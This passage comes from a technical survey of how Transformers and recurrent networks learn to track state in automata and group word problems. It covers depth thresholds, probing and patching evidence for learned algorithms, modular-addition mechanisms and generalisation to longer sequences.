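The extra layers must have made a solution for A₄ easier to find, because one already exists at any depth that is enough for A₅. Liu and colleagues used two symbols for A₄, each of which rotates objects 1 and 2 together with a third object. For A₅ they used the same two and one more, which involves object 5. A network that simulates A₅ exactly therefore also simulates A₄, at the same depth and width, if it never receives the extra symbol and object 5 is ignored.

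Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels may explain the difference between A₅ and A₄. Each A₅ label identifies one of 60 states, which is about 5.9 bits of information, compared with 3.6 bits for the 12 states of A₄, so training gets more guidance from each A₅ sequence. Other entries in their tables fit this explanation. With three layers, counting modulo 7 had a median of 99.7 per cent, which parity, with one bit per label, did not reach at any depth.

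Labels cannot be the whole explanation, however. Counting modulo 8 and tracking three parities both involve eight states and commutative groups, but at three layers their medians were 99.0 and 60.6 per cent respectively. Nobody has published an experiment that varies only the labels of A₄ and A₅, so the puzzle remains open.

### Seven layers for 100 symbols

The log-depth shortcut of combining blocks in pairs takes seven layers for 100 symbols, and A₅ reached 100 per cent at exactly seven. But the scores with fewer layers were too high for pairwise combination alone. Six layers of it cover 64 symbols, so a network that worked this way would get the first 64 states right and the rest only by chance, scoring about 65 per cent. The best six-layer network scored 98.8 per cent. With four layers this method would score 17 per cent, and the best trained network scored 46.7 per cent. At least some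 layers must therefore do more than join two blocks.

S₅, by contrast, needed more layers than expected. Pairwise combination works for S₅ as it does for A₅, with slightly different rows, so seven layers should be enough. But the trained seven-layer networks became inaccurate after about 30 symbols, and accuracy passed 99 per cent only with 13 layers.

The main results also cover only one sequence length, so they don't show how the required depth grows with length. Liu and colleagues state that they do not try to distinguish logarithmic from constant depth.

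*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tested the logarithmic threshold on a more general kind of automaton, whose transitions carry numerical weights. It trained networks to predict the full sequence of states for inputs of 64 symbols, for which the theory suggested six layers. Training met the error limit for more than half of the automata, but the depth at which the error stopped falling did not always match the prediction. For some automata, even the deepest networks exceeded the limit.

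### How far a network of fixed depth gets

More recently, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured in *Ceiling of a Task* how many symbols a network can track at a given depth. They trained Transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers on the word problems of four groups, with inputs of 8 to 256 elements. The networks had to answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate products. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training targets gave the running product at every position. Networks trained only on the final product learned none of the groups.

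The task is harder than Liu and colleagues' in two ways. Each input element could be any of the group's 60 or 120 elements, whereas Liu and colleagues used two to eight symbols for their groups of shuffles. The main score also counts only the final product, which depends on the whole input. Training lasted 6,000 to 16,000 steps with batches of 256, so the number of sequences was similar, between about 1.5 and 4.1 million. Most results come from three runs.

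On A₅, accuracy collapsed at inputs of 16 elements for two-layer networks and 64 for four-layer networks. Eight-layer networks still got 88.6 per cent of the final products right at 64. He and colleagues measured the tracked prefix, the longest prefix in which a network is right at least 90 per cent of the time at every position. It was about 8 elements for two layers, 30 for four and 110 for eight, and it changed little with the length of the input.

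| Layers | Tracked prefix on A₅ | Reach of pairwise combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

Each doubling of the depth multiplied the length of the tracked prefix by a little under four, so the length grew roughly with the square of the depth. That is faster than one step per layer and much slower than the exponential growth that pairwise combination would give. Three depths are too few to establish this pattern, and the figure for eight layers is close to 128, the longest input in this comparison.

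He and colleagues interpret the collapse as what theory predicts. They prove that if constant-depth circuits with majority gates cannot solve the word problem for A₅, then no such circuit of polynomial size does noticeably better than guessing on long random inputs, and the same applies to a Transformer of fixed depth. The trained networks did fall to guessing. But like Liu and colleagues' Theorem 4, this result sets no limit at any particular length. Four layers that each combine three blocks would cover 81 elements at a modest width, so when the four-layer networks collapsed at 64 elements, better weights existed and training did not find them.

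Their solvable test case shows this even more clearly. It combines A₄, the group of 12 even shuffles of four objects, with a counter modulo 5, which again gives 60 elements. The identity and the three double swaps in A₄ form a normal subgroup, and ignoring differences within that subgroup reduces A₄ to a counter modulo 3. The four-layer networks learned both counters almost perfectly, placing the running product in the right one of 15 classes at least 99.9 per cent of the time. They guessed among the four possibilities within each class, so they scored 25 per cent on the product itself.

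Two layers with enough width could solve A₄ at any length. As with S₃, the first layer can count modulo 3. The second can then track the double swaps as two parities, after adjusting each input according to the first count. However, four-layer networks did not find this solution in six repeated runs at 64 and 128 elements. Liu and colleagues found similar results, with three-layer networks scoring at most 49.1 per cent on A₄. Networks seem to learn counting readily in training but have more trouble learning a second count that depends on the first.

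The starting weights mattered here too. In S₅, the simplest regularity is the sign of the product, meaning the parity of the swaps. A four-layer network that computes only the sign and picks at random among the permutations with that sign is right once in 60 attempts instead of once in 120. Six of eight runs learned the sign with inputs of 32 elements, five of eight with 64, and all eight with 128. On parity, 15 of 18 runs scored at least 99.7 per cent and the other three stayed at 50 per cent. These networks had more training data per step than those of Liu and colleagues but showed the same all-or-nothing behaviour.

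*The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) reports a similar shortfall on S₅ with a stricter measure, the share of strings a model gets exactly right. Transformers with two and six layers, and one that applies the same layers repeatedly, scored at most 14.4 per cent on strings of length 40, a length within the training range. Each had five training runs of 20,000 steps. Liu and colleagues' table would lead one to expect this failure, since they needed many more steps and at least 12 layers to get the S₅ median above 90 per cent.

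### Tracking variables in text

The experiments so far give the network one symbol per step and a label for every state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a setting closer to how language models work. Its benchmark, StateBench, consists of code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms. Each text assigns values to between 2 and 16 variables, and the network has to give the final value of every variable.

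The tasks come in four levels, which follow the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition:

- *Immutable assignment:* no variable ever changes its first value.
- *Assignment by value:* a new constant can overwrite an old one, as in the resettable memory bit.
- *Self-reference:* a variable can increase by some amount, with wrap-around, so the network has to count.
- *General tracking:* two variables can swap values, which brings in shuffles such as those of S₅.

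To keep the levels comparable, the benchmark starts from a text of the general kind and replaces its swaps with simpler assignments. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same.

Transformers with 275 million parameters trained from scratch on texts with 8 to 256 assignments. On the first two levels they did well at the training lengths. On general tracking they did not fully learn even those lengths, although recurrent networks of the same size did. (How the networks fared on longer texts is a separate matter.)

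A lack of shallow solutions probably doesn't explain this. A short list can describe the effect of any block of assignments by giving, for each variable, either a new constant or the variable whose old value it now holds. Two such lists combine into a third, so eight rounds of pairwise combination cover 256 assignments.

The training signal is a more likely cause. In these texts the values appear only at the end, while Liu and colleagues gave their networks the correct state after every symbol. A direct comparison would need the same labels in both studies. The studies also differ in the number of possible states and in whether the network has to read ordinary text.

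StateBench also suggests which sequences are hard. The researchers defined a text's sensitivity as the share of steps at which a changed value could affect the final result. Sensitivity is typically 0.08 in the first two levels, because either nothing changes or later assignments overwrite most earlier ones. With swaps, it is 0.75. Among texts with swaps, the trained networks made more mistakes on the more sensitive ones, as expected from Hahn and Rofin's analysis of the difficulty with sensitive functions.

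This suggested a curriculum that starts with the least sensitive texts. The curriculum made almost no difference to Transformers without position codes or to the recurrent networks. Transformers with rotary position codes, the usual kind in current language models, improved slightly at the training lengths.

Pretraining on text, without training on the task itself, produced no usable shortcut in either study. On StateBench, models with 7 billion parameters performed at chance on general tracking at every length, even in the text format that suited them best out of six. He et al. gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters word problems of 4 to 16 elements, and included the necessary part of the multiplication table in the prompt. When they had to answer without a chain of thought, every model scored at most 3 per cent, where guessing gives 1.7 per cent. Scores were as low for the cyclic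 group with 60 elements, which small Transformers trained on the task solved in one pass. The comparison is not quite even, because the Qwen3 models had to work out the group from the prompt, while the small networks could learn it from millions of examples.

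## Which algorithm the trained networks use

A network that tracks 100 shuffles correctly might combine blocks in pairs, count something, or mix the two. Its accuracy would look the same in each case, so researchers examine the vectors inside the network to find out which method it uses.

### Probing and patching

After each layer, a Transformer holds one vector for every position in the sequence. Linear probing tests what information these vectors contain. The researcher freezes the network, collects the vectors at one layer for many inputs, and trains a classifier to predict the current state from weighted sums of each vector's entries. If the classifier predicts well on new sequences, that layer contains the state in an easily readable form.

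A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, or miss information that is present. Suppose the vectors for the six orders of three objects lie at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even orders alternating. A linear classifier can pick out any single corner, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones. Similarly, in some of the networks that Li and colleagues trained, a linear probe on the last layer could read off the state but not its parity, although the state determines the parity.

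Activation patching tests which vectors the network uses. One starts with a "clean" sequence that ends in state s and changes its first shuffle, which gives a "corrupted" sequence that ends in a different state s′. Then one runs the network on the corrupted sequence but, at one layer, overwrites the vectors at the first t positions with those from the clean run. Let D be log p(s) − log p(s′), where p is the probability that the network gives to each answer. The effect of the patch is

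(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

which is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean answer and 0 if it changes nothing.

Repeating this for every layer and every t shows how the effect of the first shuffle moves through the network. In the earlier example of pairwise combination with eight shuffles, position 8 gets its final result in layer 3 by fetching from position 4, so after layer 2 the first shuffle can affect the final answer only through position 4. Patching positions 1 to 3 at that point doesn't change the answer, but patching positions 1 to 4 restores it.

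### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues worked out what probing and patching should find for four possible algorithms:

- *Sequential:* each layer applies one more shuffle to the state.
- *Parallel:* a fixed number of layers computes every state, as in the two-layer counting procedure for S₃.
- *Associative:* each layer joins neighbouring blocks, as in the log-depth shortcut.
- *Parity-associative:* the early layers work out whether the state is an odd or an even shuffle, and the later layers find the rest by joining blocks.

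The example R, S, R, R, S, R, S, R has three swaps, so the final order must be odd. This narrows the six possible orders to BAC, ACB and CBA. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm. Their sketch doesn't specify how the network combines the remaining information.

The table shows the expected results, or signatures, after layer ℓ for a sequence of T shuffles.

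| Algorithm | Positions where a probe finds the state | Positions where a probe finds the parity | Prefix that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | a share of about ℓ/T | same as the state, or none | about ℓ positions |
| Parallel | all, from a fixed layer on | all, from a fixed layer on | one position at first, later the whole sequence |
| Associative | a share of about 2^ℓ/T | same as the state, or none | about 2^ℓ positions |
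| Parity-associative | a share of about 2^ℓ/T | all, from a fixed layer on | about 2^ℓ positions for a partial restoration |

In the parity-associative case, once the network has computed the parity, fully restoring the answer requires the whole sequence, unless the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity.

### What Li and colleagues found

To see which signatures appear, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 shuffles in S₃ and S₅, used 90 per cent for training and kept the rest for analysis. The training targets gave the state after every shuffle. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it for 20 passes through the data. Others used GPT-2, models of different sizes, or random starting weights.

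Each trained network had either the associative or the parity-associative signature. Both signatures appeared for S₃ and for S₅. Patching and probing gave the same classification for every network.

In the parity-associative networks, some patches restored the answer only halfway. The network then tended to predict an order with the wrong parity, which is expected if it had already computed the parity from the corrupted input. To check this, Li and colleagues sorted the pairs of sequences by whether the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. When they did, the length of the prefix that restored the answer grew exponentially with depth, as in the associative networks. When the parities differed, the pattern looked like that of the parallel algorithm, and the network determined the parity at around layers 3 to 5.

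Attention patterns separately support this account. The parity of the state is the parity of the number of odd shuffles so far, so a network that counts them needs heads that attend mainly to odd shuffles. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd shuffles than to even ones. The highest-scoring head in the parity-associative networks reached 90.1 per cent for S₃ and 83.6 per cent for S₅, while no head in the associative networks scored above 6 per cent. Attention in the associative networks formed a tree, with each layer reaching further back to more widely spaced positions. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, which Li and colleagues suspect come from several overlaid trees.

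For S₃, the last layers of the parity-associative networks arranged the six states as a triangular prism. One direction separated odd from even states, and the other two separated three pairs, each with one odd and one even state. The pairs varied from run to run. For S₅, the arrangement was harder to interpret. A three-dimensional picture of one network shows a similar symmetry between odd and even states. It also shows four clusters that depend on where object 1 ends up, with the fourth and fifth places sharing a cluster. The picture doesn't show how the network separates the 60 states of each parity.

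The associative networks improved on parity and on the state together, first on short prefixes and then on longer ones. The parity-associative networks first learned parity over all 100 positions, and only then began to get the full state right on longer prefixes. The associative networks tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

No network showed the sequential or the fully parallel signature. The absence of the parallel signature is unsurprising for S₅, which has no known constant-depth solution, but S₃ has a two-layer solution. A parity-associative network carries out the first half of the S₃ solution by counting swaps, but then joins blocks instead of counting rotations with signs determined by the swaps.

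### Why the outcome varies between runs

Changing only the order of the training data can be enough to switch a network from one algorithm to the other. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes with up to 12 data orders and found that size made little difference. The type of model and its starting weights mattered much more:

| Model | Starting weights from training on text | Random starting weights |
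|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about evenly split | about evenly split |
| Pythia | mostly associative | mostly parity-associative |

The two types differ in their position codes, in whether attention and the feed-forward stage run one after the other or side by side, and in whether the input and output layers share weights. The experiments don't separate these differences, so we don't know which one matters.

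Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm the networks learned by training them on another task first. In one version, networks with random weights first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents made of S₃ shuffles. Each document mixed four "topics", and each topic favoured certain shuffles. All of these networks then learned the associative algorithm when trained on the tracking task. A second set of topics had the same effect. Predicting the next symbol in completely random documents didn't change the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm, so the statistical structure of the documents must have mattered, not just the extra training.

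Training first on parity alone instead led networks with random initial weights to learn the parity-associative algorithm. It did the same for the pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Adding a loss that rewarded an early layer for encoding the parity had a similar effect.

A length curriculum did not reliably control which algorithm the models learned. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 shuffles, then 25, 50 and 100, expecting parity to be less useful on short sequences. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one, about the same split as without the curriculum.

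### How much the signatures prove

Li and colleagues point out that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence. A network that uses the associative algorithm must leave the associative signature, but another method could leave it too, so the signatures are better for ruling algorithms out than for confirming them.

The associative signature is a roughly exponential rise across layers in the share of positions where a probe finds the state. A network that joined three blocks per layer would also produce an exponential rise, as 3^ℓ instead of 2^ℓ. This is plausible because the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' shallower networks for A₅ showed that some layers do more than join two blocks. The attention tree and patching results also fit any method that collects information from wider and wider blocks.

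The absence of the parallel signature is also weaker evidence than it seems. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and pairwise combination needs only seven for 100 shuffles, so the task didn't require a shallower solution. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that training sometimes finds one when the network has few layers. For example, their three-layer network for the car on the circular track can't have relied on pairwise combination, which covers only eight symbols in three layers. Signed counting is the obvious candidate, but nobody has confirmed this with probing and patching.

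A useful experiment would train networks of two to seven layers on S₃ and look for the parallel signature in those that succeed. Li and colleagues' results can't show what such networks learn, because their networks always had more layers than they needed.

### Wall detectors on the bounded line

The best evidence that a trained network uses a constant-depth solution comes from the task of tracking a walker on a bounded line. The construction from Theorem 3 adds up all the moves as if there were no walls, finds the last time the walker was at a wall, and adds the moves made after that.

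Liu and colleagues looked at the attention heads of a network that had learned this task. One head in the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over all earlier positions, as computing a running total requires. In the fourth layer, one head concentrated on the positions where the walker had just been at the left wall, and another did the same for the right wall. Together, these heads could supply what the construction requires.

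The trained network matches the construction only in its overall plan. It had heads that attended directly to the walls, while in the construction only the feed-forward stage works out where the wall was. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks implement the constructions from their proofs, and they could interpret only a few simple models. They inspected only attention patterns, which show where a head gets its information but not what the rest of the network does with it. A stronger test would be to overwrite the output of the heads that attend to walls and check whether the predicted cell changes as expected.

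There is some evidence that Transformers trained on parity don't learn the two-state machine. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for signs of this machine in trained networks. In a recurrent network, the hidden vectors for different inputs gradually merged when the inputs led to the same state. In a Transformer, the hidden vectors showed no clear merging, although a similar pattern appeared in the attention weights. This fits a network that computes an intermediate quantity such as a count, because two sequences with the same parity can contain different numbers of 1s. Other explanations are also possible, and the study leaves open how a Transformer could build an algorithm from such mergers.

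### Objects in boxes

Language models that have not trained on a tracking task can use yet another method. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being put in, removed or moved, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". This task doesn't require composing shuffles, because each operation names its objects. An object's location depends only on the last operation that mentions it, as with the resettable memory bit.

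Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the vector at the last word. The first set predicted where each of 100 possible objects was, whichever box the question asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects that the text mentioned, against about 12 per cent by chance. The second set predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and these probes were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The model therefore seems to collect the relevant information when the question becomes clear, rather than keep a running record of all the boxes.

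Tang and colleagues then looked in earlier layers for earlier contents of the same box, which would appear there if the model updated the contents step by step across layers. The earlier contents were not easier to find in those layers. They were only somewhat less readable than the final contents, and could be read at around the same layers, which suggests that the model processes the operations in parallel. Tang and colleagues contrast this with Li and colleagues' results and suspect that the difference arises because the texts name the objects directly.

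The parallel method that the model learned from ordinary text was also cruder than a correct shortcut, such as finding the last operation on each object. It usually works, but when an object leaves a box, the model attaches a tag that makes the object's name less likely as an answer in general, not only for that box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of error, confirmed them in tests and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

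### Decompositions in modular addition

Researchers understand the learned mechanism best for modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n. This is a single composition step in a cyclic group, so it doesn't test how depth grows with sequence length. Liu and colleagues also distinguish their counters, which add up T inputs, from these networks, which add only two. But the task does show whether training finds the algebraic structure of a group.

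One way to use that structure is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a counter into smaller ones. Since 66 = 6 × 11, and 6 and 11 share no factor greater than 1, a number's remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 determine its remainder modulo 66. For instance, if a number's remainders are 4 and 7, its remainder modulo 66 is 40. A network could therefore add modulo 6 and modulo 11 separately and find the one answer that fits both.

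In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) initially expected to find this algorithm. They trained Transformers and simpler feed-forward networks with one to four layers and found that each first-layer neuron responds to its inputs through waves of the form cos(2πfa/n + φ), where the whole number f is the neuron's frequency.

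If n = 66 and f = 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. These numbers form a coset, and a neuron of this kind performs part of the computation in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. But many of the learned frequencies didn't divide n, and neurons using them behaved much like the others. With n = 67, which is prime, a wave of frequency 11 almost repeats every six numbers, because six steps take it through 66/67 of a full turn. The neuron then responds strongly to a set of numbers that are a few steps of six apart, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset.

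One account describes the learned algorithm as an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the correct answer is the number on which the frequencies agree best. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the same final step in two-layer networks as a majority vote.

The number of frequencies needed grows only like log n. If the network gives each candidate answer k the score Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over m randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues prove that it leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

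m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 66, five frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth of the top score with a probability of 90 per cent. For n = 6,600, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew like log n if the networks had more than one hidden layer or learned their own input codes. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes used about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the two kinds of network differ.

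This account resolved a disagreement in earlier work, which had found two mechanisms in networks trained on modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza". Both place a and b on a circle, but the clock adds their angles while the pizza averages the two points. McCracken and colleagues showed that neurons in both respond to approximate cosets, so the two are different ways to carry out the same strategy. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) later compared hundreds of learned circuits statistically and found them similar.

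When n has suitable factors, training does use them. For n = 66, frequencies that produce exact cosets appeared more often than others in every type of network that McCracken and colleagues tried. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner version of the pattern in networks trained on several counters side by side, all modulo the same prime. These networks learned a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem, and their neurons were active only on coset structures.

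### Counting or composing

The decompositions in modular addition are less demanding than those behind constant-depth shortcuts. A network can compute the remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 at the same time because neither depends on the other. In S₃, however, it must count swaps before it can count rotations.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how two-layer networks learn group products, leaves open when training favours algebraic shortcuts over joining blocks. The experiments suggest that this depends on how the counts relate to each other. Training readily finds independent counts, as in modular addition and the parity stage of shuffle tracking. It can also find a count followed by a lookup, as on the bounded line. Where one count depends on another, networks with enough layers tend to join blocks instead. The four-layer networks of He and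 colleagues had too few layers to do this and stopped at the first count. The main sign that training can also learn dependent counts is the success of three-layer networks on the circular track.

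## How far the learned shortcuts hold beyond the training data

A shortcut must give the right states for every possible input. A trained network with near-perfect test accuracy may still compute a function that matches the shortcut on typical inputs but gives wrong states on rare ones.

### The counts that training leaves out

For parity, we can work out which inputs training leaves out. The one-layer solution counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd or even, so for inputs of 100 symbols its table needs 101 correct entries, one for each count from 0 to 100.

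Training on fair random bits provides examples for only some of the table's entries. The number of 1s among 100 fair bits averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and lies between 35 and 65 in 99.8 per cent of sequences. The lower part of the table also gets examples, because every position has a label and counts are smaller earlier in each sequence. But a count above 75 occurs in only about one sequence in 11 million, and Liu and colleagues' longest runs used 5 million sequences, so the top quarter of the table usually gets no training.

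Ordinary feed-forward units don't repeat at regular intervals as sine units do, so their output may not keep alternating between odd and even beyond the counts in the data. If the entries for all counts above 75 were wrong, the network would fail on about 10^23 sequences, but a test on 2,048 random ones would almost certainly show no errors. Liu and colleagues expect such errors on rare counts.

A network that joins blocks in pairs doesn't have this weakness. For parity, a block's effect is either "flip" or "leave unchanged", so the network has only four combinations to learn, all of them common in the training data. For S₃ there are 36. Liu and colleagues suggest that their log-depth construction may help find shortcuts that still work when the data changes.

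### Unusual and longer sequences

To test the counting explanation, Liu and colleagues trained Transformers on sequences of 40 fair bits, with the correct parity as the label at every position. They then tested them on sequences of the same length in which each bit was 1 with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Accuracy fell sharply as this probability moved away from one half. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy at every probability tested.

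When Liu and colleagues grouped the test sequences by their number of 1s, accuracy fell as the count moved away from the typical 20. It fell more for low counts than for high ones, which is surprising because low counts occur at the start of every training sequence. They suggest that the networks learn to associate counts with positions. A count of two is normal at position 4, but only about one in 1.3 billion sequences of 40 fair bits has two or fewer 1s. If an attention head passes on a plain average, the network needs the position to recover the count, so examples at position 4 may not help at position 40. Adding a random shift to the position codes during training, so that each count occurred with many different codes, greatly improved accuracy on low counts.

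Liu and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on parity and nested brackets at length 40, then tested them at lengths of up to 128. The Transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40, while the LSTMs remained perfect. Randomly shifting positions by up to 400 during training exposed the Transformers to all the position codes in the test. This improved their accuracy considerably on both tasks but didn't make it perfect. Removing the position codes had a similar effect.

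For parity, the number of ones in a sequence can explain the remaining errors. No training sequence contains more than 40 ones, but 128 fair bits contain 64 on average. At a fixed length, training on biased as well as fair bits would cover more of the possible counts, but longer sequences always introduce new counts.

In-distribution accuracy is also a poor predictor of which networks will do well on longer sequences. On the line of nine cells, sinusoidal position encodings worked about as well as encodings that grow in proportion to the position at test length 40, but did much worse at length 80.

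Liu and colleagues use these results to connect two meanings of "shortcut". In machine learning the word usually refers to a misleading statistical pattern, such as the grass around cows that an image classifier uses to identify them. A computational shortcut is a shallow network that gives the right answer on every input. They argue that a computational shortcut can become a statistical one if training finds only part of it. The network then relies on an intermediate quantity, such as a count, that it handles correctly only within the range of the training data. A recurrent network that stores only the current state avoids this problem because it doesn't use such a quantity.

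The distinction also resolves an apparent conflict with earlier work. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested recurrent networks and Transformers on tasks from all four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. They concluded that Transformers could not recognise even regular languages, the lowest level. Liu and colleagues reply that the study measured something close to performance on longer sequences, where their own trained Transformers also failed. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, and the 2022 study doesn't show that Transformers can't represent these automata at a given length.

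### Writing the state down

Liu and colleagues found a remedy that makes a Transformer work step by step. They trained it on sequences that alternate between inputs and states (σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂ and so on). At test time, the network predicts each state and adds it to the sequence before reading the next input, using the written states as a scratchpad.

The scratchpad alone didn't improve performance on longer sequences, because the network can ignore the written states and compute each answer from all the inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of distant positions. This pushes the network to rely on the latest state and the latest input, which are all it needs. Parity has only four combinations of state and input, and all four are common at every position in training. With both changes, the network stayed accurate on sequences with unusual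 numbers of 1s and on sequences up to 128 symbols long. Recency bias probably would not help without a scratchpad, because the answer would then depend on distant inputs.

This solution loses the main advantage of a shortcut, its speed, because the network has to make T predictions one after another.

More recent experiments confirm that the scratchpad overcomes the depth limit. He and colleagues trained four-layer Transformers to write out the running product of elements of A₅, and the networks solved the task at every length tested, up to 128. Erasing the written products at test time reduced accuracy to chance, so the networks depended on them. Networks given a scratchpad with fewer steps than the input has elements did not solve the task.

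How well a scratchpad works on longer sequences depends on its format. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) had Transformers read a whole list of numbers before writing out the running sums modulo some number. The Transformers learned more efficiently this way than with a label at each position, but their solutions did not extend to longer lists. At each step, the network must find the right input in the earlier text, whereas in Liu and colleagues' format that input always comes just before the prediction.

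### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether learning one length helps with another. For each length from 2 to L, they found the smallest number of training sequences that let at least one of 15 runs learn addition modulo 5 at that length alone. They then divided the sum of these numbers by the number needed to learn all the lengths together. The ratio is near 1 if the network learns each length separately and well above 1 if it reuses what it learns.

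The score is the total data that separate models for each length need, divided by the data that one model needs to handle all the lengths. Recurrent networks scored far above 1, whether they were trained with a label at each position or with only the final sum as a label. Transformers scored about 1 or less in every format. With written-out sums they scored 0.28, so one Transformer needed about 3.6 times as much data as the separate Transformers combined. Only the models with high scores worked on sequences longer than those in training.

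If Transformers learn little from short sequences about long ones, it may be better to train on fewer, longer sequences. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove that if two Transformers with fixed-precision numbers and no positional encodings agree on all strings up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. A learner therefore needs examples long enough to reveal any difference between its network and the correct one.

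Their bound on the error for long strings is proportional to

1 / (N · a(K)), with a(K) = Pr[Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C],

where N is the number of training strings, K their maximum length and s the number of symbols. Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. Suppose s = 2 and C = 10. Then a(K) is about 0.001 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Further increases in length help much less, because a(K) can't exceed 1.

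In the experiments, ordinary training showed the same pattern on tasks such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred. The theorem concerns idealised learners that are assumed to find a network that fits the data, so it does not show whether gradient descent finds one.

The bounds don't apply to most of the semiautomata in this field. The output of each of these networks and the difference between two of them both behave like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Parity, the resettable memory bit and all non-trivial groups require returning to earlier states, so no network of this type can compute them at every length. For parity, training on longer sequences would cover a wider range of counts, but no finite length would cover every count.

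### Recurrent networks on longer sequences

A recurrent network has an advantage on longer sequences because it applies the same update at every step. Liu and colleagues found another advantage when they hid some of the state labels during training on S₅. As the labels became sparser, the Transformers' accuracy fell but the LSTM's did not.

Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train because each step needs the result of the one before. State-space models avoid this by using an update that is linear in the memory, which allows the steps to be combined in parallel. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) trained several such models and a Transformer on sequences of 128 elements and tested them on 256. The tasks were the word problems of six solvable groups: counting modulo 2 and 3, D₈, S₃, S₄ and a group called H₃. A test sequence counted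 as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

| Model | Layers | Groups solved at length 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | none |
| Mamba with positive factors only | 1 | none |
| Mamba with signed factors | 1 | modulo 2 |
| Mamba with signed factors | 2 | modulo 2, D₈, H₃ |
| AUSSM (complex factors) | 1 or 2 | modulo 2, modulo 3 |
| DeltaProduct | 1 | all six |

The differences come largely from how each model can update its memory. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, multiplies each number in its memory by a positive factor, so it can't flip a sign to track parity. Allowing negative factors makes this possible, and complex factors can rotate a number through a third of a circle to count modulo 3. DeltaProduct multiplies the whole memory by a product of reflections. Swapping two objects can be written as a reflection, and any shuffle can be done as a series of swaps, so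 a single layer can represent any of these groups.

More layers helped only sometimes. With a second layer, the signed model solved D₈ and H₃, but it got only 19 per cent of the sequences right on S₃, although two layers should be enough in theory. The AUSSM, which can represent more than the signed model, solved none of the groups in which order matters. Heo and colleagues attribute this to training.

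The Transformer's scores of zero are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scoring is strict and the model's one layer is fewer than the known constructions use for S₃ and S₄. Its failure on parity is stronger evidence, because one layer is enough for parity at any fixed length.

Even recurrent networks can fail if small errors build up in memory. Suppose a network tracks parity with a single number, 1 for even and −1 for odd, and multiplies it by −1 each time it reads a 1. If an error changes the number from 1 to 0.9, reading two more 1s brings it back to 0.9, not to 1. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that if a linear update, possibly with a constant added, returns every state to exactly where it started, it also preserves any error in the directions that separate the states, so later errors add to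 earlier ones. A curved function such as tanh, which flattens out at its ends, can pull 0.9 back towards a fixed value.

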